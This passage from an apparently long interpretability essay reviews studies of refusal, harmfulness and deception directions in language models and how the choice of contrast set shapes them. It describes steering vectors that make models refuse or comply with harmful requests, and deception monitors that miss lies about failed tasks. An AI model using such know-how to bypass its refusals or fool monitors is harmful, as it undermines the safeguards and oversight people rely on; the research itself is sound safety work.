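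sorted by request: d = h + (refusal rate on harmful − refusal rate on harmless) × r

sorted by reply: d = r + (harmful share of refused − harmful share of answered) × h.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Let h be the difference in mean activation due to harmfulness, and r the difference due to refusal. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives h + 0.8r, and subtracting the answered mean from the refused mean gives 0.8h + r. If h and r are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. When the model rarely makes mistakes, relabelling the examples hardly changes the direction, and neither direction separates harmfulness from refusal. To isolate refusal, a researcher needs the same proportion of harmful requests in the refused and answered sets.

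### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes as a test. They recorded activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's.

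At each token, they computed the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which mean was closer to the activations for harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these activations were closer on average to the mean for the same kind of request, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, these activations were closer to the mean for requests that got the same response, refusal or answer. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

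Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two was low, for example about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but in the other two models the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

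Both directions came mainly from the same two groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, although their names suggest different foils. The researchers recorded the activations at a different token for each direction. The same contrast can therefore yield two nearly perpendicular directions, so specifying a direction requires giving the token position as well as the foil.

To distinguish the effects of the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. In an ordinary conversation, a model that classifies a request as more harmful is more likely to refuse, but here it should be more likely to say "Certainly".

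For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". Both directions cause refusals in ordinary conversation, but they pushed the answer to this question in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first direction represents harmfulness, while the second mainly carries a superficial signal to refuse.

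The comparison is somewhat uneven because they added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all the tokens because it had little effect on the earlier ones alone. Some of the difference between the results may therefore come from which tokens they steered. In a more even comparison, they computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several tokens and added each one to the tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the answers most.

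Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Vincent Siu and colleagues that a direction from refused harmful requests minus refused harmless ones, computed at the end of the prompt, may not produce refusals effectively, as expected if refusal cancels in the subtraction. But Zhao and colleagues also studied models that answered harmful requests after further training. They subtracted the mean for answered harmless requests from the mean for answered harmful ones. Neither set contained refusals, yet adding the resulting direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

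In the simple model, both of these directions are h, so they should have had similar effects. The further training may have left a signal to refuse in the activations but stopped it from determining the reply. In any case, a direction can cause refusals even if it did not come from a contrast between refusing and answering.

### Harm and refusal in four more models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper computed the harm direction from pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The harmless request in each pair is a closer foil than requests from a general collection like Alpaca. For the refusal direction, the paper subtracted the mean activation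 for answered requests from the mean for refused ones, at the token just before the model begins its reply or its reasoning.

In GPT-OSS, the harm direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later position. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977. The harmful/harmless and refused/answered labels are nearly interchangeable there, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the inference that refusal depends on harm at that point "close to tautological".

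OLMo refused about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, whereas Llama refused nine out of ten in a similar test. If neither refused any harmless requests, sorting by whether the request is harmful would give about h + 0.17r in OLMo and h + 0.9r in Llama. The same method can therefore produce mostly a harmfulness direction in one model and a nearly even mixture of harmfulness and refusal in another.

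Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test of asking a model whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in a larger Qwen2.5 model and 23% in Llama 3.1. A stricter test matched the lengths of the steering vectors and included random directions for comparison. The Llama result did not reproduce in that test, where the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". This study's evidence that the harm direction causes judgments of harm therefore comes only from Qwen. The failure in Llama 3.1 is also a reason for caution about Zhao's positive result in the closely related Llama 3.

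Another experiment tested which differences between requests affect refusal. For 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo's activations from one request into the other and measured the change in refusal and moral judgment scores. As the copied parts covered more directions associated with moral content, they eventually reproduced 66% of the effect that copying everything had on moral judgment, but levelled off at about 24% of its effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

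This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends on harm more than on wider moral considerations, though the confidence interval for the study's measure of the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal in that model seems to depend on moral content more broadly. The result for Qwen was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. So the explanation of why a model refuses rather than answers may differ between models, even when the fact and foil are the same.

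### Eleven kinds of request to decline

Harm is only one reason to decline a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions from 11 groups of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others leave out essential information, require something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person.

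In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and many fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most similar. The least similar were the direction for incomplete requests and one from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. Directions from separate samples of the same group usually had similarities above 0.95, so sampling variation cannot explain the spread. Subject matter alone cannot explain it either, because each group covered many subjects and each subject appeared in several groups.

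Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions varied less when they compared only categories of harmful request. In Qwen2, for example, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, while the average for the corresponding harmfulness direction was 0.60. Refusal directions seem to diverge most when the reasons for declining go beyond harm.

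Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen. They chose test requests so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Ten of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 88% on harmful requests and at least 85% on harmless requests in all three models. The remaining direction, for incomplete requests, raised the rate on harmful requests to 92% in Gemma but only 65% in Llama, and left it at 50% in Qwen.

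The steered models often gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the direction used. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model steered with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person replied that it was an AI and could not act in the world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given on 25 harmful requests for each direction. The table shows the most common result for five directions.

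| Source of direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Harm (48%) | Harm (64%) |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Unsupported task | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Hate speech | Harm (72%) | Harm (88%) | Harm (100%) |
| General harmful requests | Harm (100%) | Harm (80%) | Harm (100%) |

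The reason given for refusing usually matched the source of the direction in Gemma, but less reliably in the other two models. To separate the type of refusal from the topic, Joad and colleagues rewrote the requests behind some of the directions, keeping the topic but inviting a different type of refusal. Rewriting harmful requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of Gemma's refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the intended kind, and two had no effect.

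### A different explanation or only a different manner

Joad and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the directions differ mainly in how the model refuses, not in whether it does. This is largely true at high steering strengths, but other results show that the directions also differ in their effect on whether the model refuses. At less than a third of the main strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Removing a direction derived from harmful requests also affected refusals of such requests more than refusals of unclear or impossible ones.

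We can learn little about the foil from these 11 directions, because ten of them used the same pool of harmless requests as the negative set. Subtracting one of these ten from another cancels the shared foil, so the difference between the directions for hate speech and incomplete requests is a contrast between two kinds of request to decline. That contrast is relevant to why the model refused by citing harm rather than by saying that it didn't understand. How the model refuses is a separate question from whether it refuses, and its foil is another kind of refusal. Most of the directions may still work equally well for explaining why the model refused rather than answered. Whether their similar effects indicate a single underlying feature is a further question.

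Changing the foil from harmless to harmful requests alters the explanation more. If we ask why a model refused a harmful request but answered a harmless one, we can cite the harmfulness of the first. If the model answered an equally harmful request, Lipton's difference condition rules out that explanation, and we have to look for another difference between the requests, such as their wording.

Joad and colleagues made this change in a supplementary analysis of Gemma that uses all four combinations of request and reply. The table gives the average cosine similarity between directions when different parts of the contrast change.

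| First contrast | Second contrast | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | The same, from other samples | 0.93 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refused harmful − answered harmless | 0.47 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.28 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.10 |

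In the second row, the foil changes while the positive set still consists of refused harmful requests. The change has a large effect, with the similarity falling from 0.93 to 0.47. This comparison is close to the direct test that the deception experiments lacked.

The size of the effect depends on the examples, though. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from XSTest, with refused harmful requests as the fact and answered harmless ones as the foil. It was almost as similar to directions whose foil was answered harmful requests (0.68) as to directions whose foil was answered harmless ones (0.70). This may be because XSTest's harmless requests are worded similarly to harmful ones, which makes them more like answered harmful requests as a foil.

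The table also shows that either the simple model with h and r is wrong for Gemma or the groups differ in some further way. Under that model, both contrasts in the third row should isolate refusal, so their similarity should be close to 1, but it is 0.28. Sampling error explains some of this, since directions from separate samples of refused and answered harmless requests had an average similarity of 0.77. The remaining gap suggests that the difference between refusing and answering is not the same for harmful requests as for harmless ones. A model might refuse harmful requests because of what they ask for and harmless ones because of a single word.

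Joad and colleagues conclude from the low similarity in the last row that the usual refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not a general refusal direction. Their result is hard to reconcile with Zhao's finding that, near the end of the prompt, harmless requests that a model will refuse resemble refused harmful ones. The two studies used different models and different examples of mistaken refusals, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

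## Whether steering or a shared component frees a direction from its foil

Directions from ten of the eleven groups of requests that Joad and colleagues studied made models refuse most requests, although many of the directions were only moderately similar to one another. Results like this suggest a reply to the argument about foils. Researchers need a contrast to find a direction, but what they find may be a real part of the model that works the same way whichever contrast they used. They might show this with further evidence about the feature, with steering experiments, or by combining many foils so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

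### Discovery and confirmation

A doctor who compares Smith with Jones and learns that syphilis causes paresis can then explain other patients' paresis without referring to Jones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view of neural networks. They compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They also argue that a network contains its own explanation, namely the computations that lead from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This standard does not include the prompts that led the researcher to the explanation.

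Success on the original contrast is weak evidence that a direction corresponds to such a feature, even with new examples, because features that are aliased in the old examples are aliased in the new ones too. For example, intent and instruction are aliased when the contrast is between instructed lies and honest mistakes. The table shows how three possible directions would score four kinds of case.

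| What the direction tracks | Instructed lie | Honest mistake | Spontaneous lie | Truthful answer under instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three perfectly separate instructed lies from honest mistakes. To tell the three apart, a researcher needs spontaneous lies or truthful answers given under instruction, which are in neither of the original sets.

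New examples of the same kind do protect against a different error, which is overestimating an effect by measuring it on the examples used to find it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single neurons that respond to particular concepts. In one representative model, the gap between a neuron's average response to its concept and its response to other text was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to select the neuron, but only about 2 on new ones. Some neurons did worse than a comparison group chosen for made-up concepts.

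Better evidence comes from a contrast that the researcher did not use to find the feature. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 similar questions about real ones. The output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, separated the two groups perfectly. The same head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that it was not only detecting the odd look of invented names.

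The new contrast makes it more likely that the model's internal signal depends on more than the prompt's surface features. It also corrects the signal's label, since the signal seems to reflect how familiar an entity is to the model rather than whether the entity exists. However, one head can carry two distinctions along different directions, so the result does not establish that a single direction accounts for both.

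Other evidence could come from finding that a direction computed against an unrelated foil points the same way, or from tracing which layers produce the feature and which use it. With enough such evidence, a researcher could reasonably stop mentioning the original foil, but would still need to state which inputs the claim covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanation that is faithful for trivia questions may not be faithful when the model is negotiating or reporting on its own work.

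### Steering as an intervention

Someone who trusts steering may think it provides this evidence directly, because it shows that a direction causes a behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007) supports this idea. On this account, one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change to the first factor that can affect the second only through the first.

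Woodward illustrates this with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. But setting the needle with a randomising device does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm. Lowering the pressure would change both, but it would not count as an intervention on the reading, because pressure affects the storm by a route that does not pass through the reading.

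Steering adds a vector directly to the model's activation, whereas detecting a feature only reads the activation that a prompt produces. The effect of steering does not depend on the foil, because a given vector changes the model in the same way whether the researcher computed it from a careful contrast or drew it at random. If adding the vector makes the model lie, the vector is a cause of lying in that setting.

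But a steering result is also a comparison. Woodward writes that causes make a difference "in comparison with some appropriately chosen alternative", and steering experiments usually have at least two such alternatives. For example, Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma for answers in JSON, a format for structured data. The model always wrapped them in code fences, the rows of backticks that mark text as code. Adding one direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant word pairs.

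Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones shows that adding the vector changed the output. Comparing the vector with random directions shows that a disturbance of that size is not enough to produce the change. Neither comparison shows what to call the direction. Suppose a researcher adds the direction that mixes intent with instruction and the model starts to lie, while random directions have no effect. Either part of the mixture could still have caused the lying. Adding the vector is a proper intervention on the activation but not on intent, because it can change the output by a route that bypasses intent. To separate the two parts, the researcher would also have to compare the vector with a direction that contains the instruction alone.

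This is also a practical problem, because a vector's name may describe only part of its effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering with a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

The measure of success adds another contrast. Wu and colleagues computed a direction for Paris by subtracting a neutral baseline from the average activation for sentences about the city, then tested whether adding the direction made words associated with Paris more likely relative to words associated with Tokyo. A direction that only made the model write about large cities might raise the likelihood of both equally and so fail the test, even though it separates sentences about Paris from neutral ones.

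A direction may also be relevant even if steering with it fails. Woodward discusses an example of Hesslow's in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pills would not change the overall risk, but they would still be a direct cause of thrombosis, as one could show by holding pregnancy fixed. A direction might likewise affect the output by two routes that cancel.

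### Similar averages from different directions

Two directions that steer equally well need not capture the same feature. For example, the seven prompt styles that Braun and colleagues compared gave directions that often differed widely, yet every style had a positive steering effect on average.

Braun and colleagues measured how much steering raised the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. Raising the difference between two logits by 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 2.7. On the six behaviours that responded best, steering raised the difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt style, multiplying the odds by about 8 to 23. On the six that responded worst, the average effect was negative for some styles. Steering lowered the desired answer's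 relative logit on about a third of questions overall, and on 29% to 43% depending on the style.

In a thesis that extends this work, Braun found that different styles largely succeeded on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of styles. They agreed much less on individual questions. The style that used only worked examples was negatively correlated with many of the others, so it tended to help on questions where they did badly. Directions with similar average effects can therefore act on a model in different ways.

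Sampling error cannot explain why the directions differed, because directions from separate large samples in the same style had cosine similarities above 0.99. But some of the difference may come from the token position where the researchers recorded activations. In four of the styles, they appended the answer and recorded at the answer token. In the other three, they recorded just before the model would produce an answer, when it is doing different processing.

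Woodward notes that to control something, we want to know which interventions change it, how, and under what background circumstances, as well as what causes it. We can't learn most of this from an average effect. But the experiment is reassuring for someone who only wants to shift the average, because no style of prompt was clearly better than the rest. It covered only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

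### Directions that detect but do not control

Galeone and colleagues' test with questions about invented entities clearly shows that a direction can work for detection but not for steering. The difference of means between the invented and real entities separated the two groups perfectly. But when they added this direction to Gemma's activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

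They also built two directions from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each word the model can produce. A "detection" direction contrasted cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The". A "refusal" direction contrasted words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The table compares all three directions.

| Direction | Separates invented from real entities | Cosine similarity with refusal direction | Effect of adding it |
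|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | AUROC 1.000 | −0.06 | More fabrication |
| Detection direction from output weights | AUROC about 1 | 0.12 | Fabrication falls from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusal direction from output weights | AUROC about 0.7 | 1 | More refusals |

The first two directions both separate the groups almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity is only 0.11. Many different directions can detect the same distinction, so a good detector does not identify a unique feature.

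Galeone and colleagues interpret the results as a gap between what the model detects and what it acts on. The choice of foil may account for some of this gap. The difference of means contrasts questions about invented entities with questions about real ones, while the steering test concerns why the model refused a question about an invented entity rather than fabricating an answer. Gemma fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, so the two sets of questions differed much more in whether the entity existed than in whether the model refused.

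Galeone and colleagues suggest that the difference of means captured differences in prompt structure. A more suitable contrast would use invented entities in both sets and compare questions the model refused with questions it answered. They took their refusal direction from the output weights instead, so their experiment does not test this explanation. A poorly chosen foil would more naturally explain a weak effect than a reversed one.

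They also tried rotating the detection direction from the output weights by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions about obviously invented entities, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73%. On questions about invented treaties, dates and other plausible fabrications, it raised them from 13% to 60%. It caused only one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. But they compared the rotated direction only with no steering on these questions, so we can't tell whether the rotation helped. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, 90% with the rotated one, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. With so few questions, the differences between directions could easily be due to chance.

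The study also shows that a low cosine similarity between two directions is not enough to predict how differently a model will behave when one adds each of them. The detection and refusal directions from the output weights had a similarity of 0.12 to 0.20 in all four models that Galeone and colleagues compared, yet Gemma 2 2B usually fabricated an answer while Llama 3.2 1B always refused. Even for code fences, where one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour, the difference of means between fenced and unfenced answers was nearly perpendicular to that direction.

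### Averaging over foils

A direction that depends too much on one foil can be computed against several foils and averaged. Because the positive mean is the same each time, the average equals the direction computed against a single pooled foil that gives each of them equal weight, so it still depends on the choice of foils.

In the constructed example, the directions from the four foils average to (0.5, 1, 0.75, −0.25), where the entries again stand for false statement, intent to mislead, instruction to deceive and fictional frame. The cosine similarity between this average and intent alone is

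1 / √(0.5² + 1² + 0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.73.

The best of the four separate directions has a similarity of 0.71 with intent, so averaging barely helps. The result also depends on the mixture. If the researcher counts honest answers twice, because they are easy to collect, the similarity falls to 0.70.

Averaging over foils can be useful when a steering vector has to work from many starting points, but it may not answer the question about any one foil. Ylikoski treats an explanandum with several foils as a cluster of simpler explananda, each with a single foil. The averaged direction contains a large component for the instruction to deceive. That component cannot explain why the model lied rather than telling the truth under the same instruction.

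### Keeping only what the foils have in common

A stricter approach is to keep only the part that all the directions share. This removes false statement, which the directions from honest mistakes and fiction lack. It also removes instruction, which the direction from truthful answers under instruction lacks, and the fictional frame, which appears in only one direction. Only intent remains. In Ylikoski's terms, a foil is redundant if the answer for another foil already explains it, and here intent distinguishes the lies from all four foils.

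The features in a real model are not labelled, but a researcher can still find the part that the directions share. The directions can differ only along the differences between the foils' means, so removing everything along those differences from any of the directions leaves the same vector. In the example, the differences between the foils span false statement, instruction and fictional frame, so removing these three leaves (0, 1, 0, 0).

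The result still depends on which foils the researcher included.

| Foils | Shared part of the directions |
|---|---|
| All four | Intent |
| All except truthful answers under instruction | Intent and instruction |
| Honest answers and truthful answers under instruction only | False statement and intent |
| All four, plus true statements meant to mislead | Nothing |

The foil in the last row, (0, 1, 0, 0), has the intent to mislead but is not false. The lies differ from it in being false and instructed, but neither feature distinguishes them from all the other foils. More generally, the shared part contains whatever is present in the lies and absent from every foil. If the lies were all longer than the responses in every negative set, the shared part would also include length.

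Adding foils therefore makes the shared part smaller and more specific, and may eliminate it, but does not lead to a single answer that suits every purpose. Ylikoski's complete explanation, which covers every possible foil, instead grows as foils are added, because it has to include everything that distinguishes the fact from any of them. Someone who wants to isolate intent has to include foils that match the lies in other respects and exclude those that match them in intent, which requires knowing, at least roughly, which responses are intentional.

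The calculation also assumes that the features are perpendicular. If a model represents intent partly along the same direction as falsehood, removing falsehood removes some of the intent. A difference between two foils may also be partly sampling noise, and removing it may discard a useful part of the direction.

### Separating and auditing components

Hiramatsu and colleagues use their autoencoder to separate the components of a direction with only one negative set. To name a component, they add it to a model's activations and have a language model describe how the steered answers differ from the unsteered ones. They then score each description on new prompts and use a panel of language models to select distinct components that are relevant to the positive dataset.

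The method can reveal an unwanted component, such as the one for rejecting requests in the researchers' "unsafe" direction. But it learns from differences between the positive examples and one particular foil, so, like the subtraction, it misses features that the two sets share. The researchers also say that the right criterion for selecting components depends on the application. Repeating the procedure with other negative sets would show which components recur.

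Wu and colleagues specify controls that a steering claim should pass, though they do not separate components. Researchers should choose the layer and strength on some concepts and test them on others. They should set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so that it is comparable across models. Adding the direction for a concept should make that concept more likely than a control concept, adding the control's direction should do the reverse, and adding random directions should do neither.

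In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, steering seemed to become steadily more effective with size when the researchers used a fixed layer, an unscaled vector and the probability of a single word. With the full controls, between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed in each model, and there was no significant trend with size, though the data do not exclude a moderate increase. Steering also had a positive effect in all five larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

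### Choosing and reporting a foil

No method removes the need for a foil, so researchers have to choose one based on what they want to know. Ylikoski argues that this doesn't make the explanation subjective, because the question is "wholly up to the recipient" but whether an answer is adequate is not. Once a researcher has chosen a foil, anyone else who uses the same model, examples, layer and token position will compute the same vector.

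Stating the foil makes the result objective in this sense, though a researcher's name for the direction may still be wrong. Researchers could also try many foils and report only the one with the best AUROC. They can guard against this by choosing the foil before they see the results and reporting tests against several others.

Lipton requires fact and foil to have similar histories, which gives one criterion for choosing the foil. If the aim is to isolate a feature, the honest responses should match the deceptive ones in topic, length, persona, instructions and anything else that could separate the sets. The closest match would often be an honest response to the same prompt.

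The foil should also fit the kind of deception one fears. Ylikoski summarises five sources of contrast that Hesslow identified. Someone who asks why a barn burned down may be comparing it with similar barns that did not burn, or with the same barn on earlier days. We may also compare what happened with what a theory treats as normal, what we expected, or what someone ought to have done.

Similar choices arise with deceptive models. A company that monitors a deployed model needs to distinguish lies from the model's ordinary responses, including jokes, fiction and mistakes, because these ordinary responses will cause most of the false alarms. Someone who suspects that further training made a model deceptive should compare it with the earlier version on the same prompts. For a model that might hide its own failures, a good foil is an honest report of a similar failure, since both responses then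 follow a failure.

These two criteria can conflict. Honest answers to the same prompt may isolate a feature well but differ from most of the text a monitor is used on. A reasonable compromise is to compute the direction against a closely matched foil and then test it against all the kinds of honest response that occur in use.

A report of the result could then read as follows, with invented numbers:

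> "We took the mean response-token activation at layer 20 over 400 uninstructed lies about failed tasks and subtracted the mean over 400 honest reports of similar failures. The resulting direction ranked new lies above honest reports with an AUROC of 0.91, but above honest mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.64. Adding it raised the rate of lying about failures from 5% to 40%, compared with 6% for random directions of the same length."
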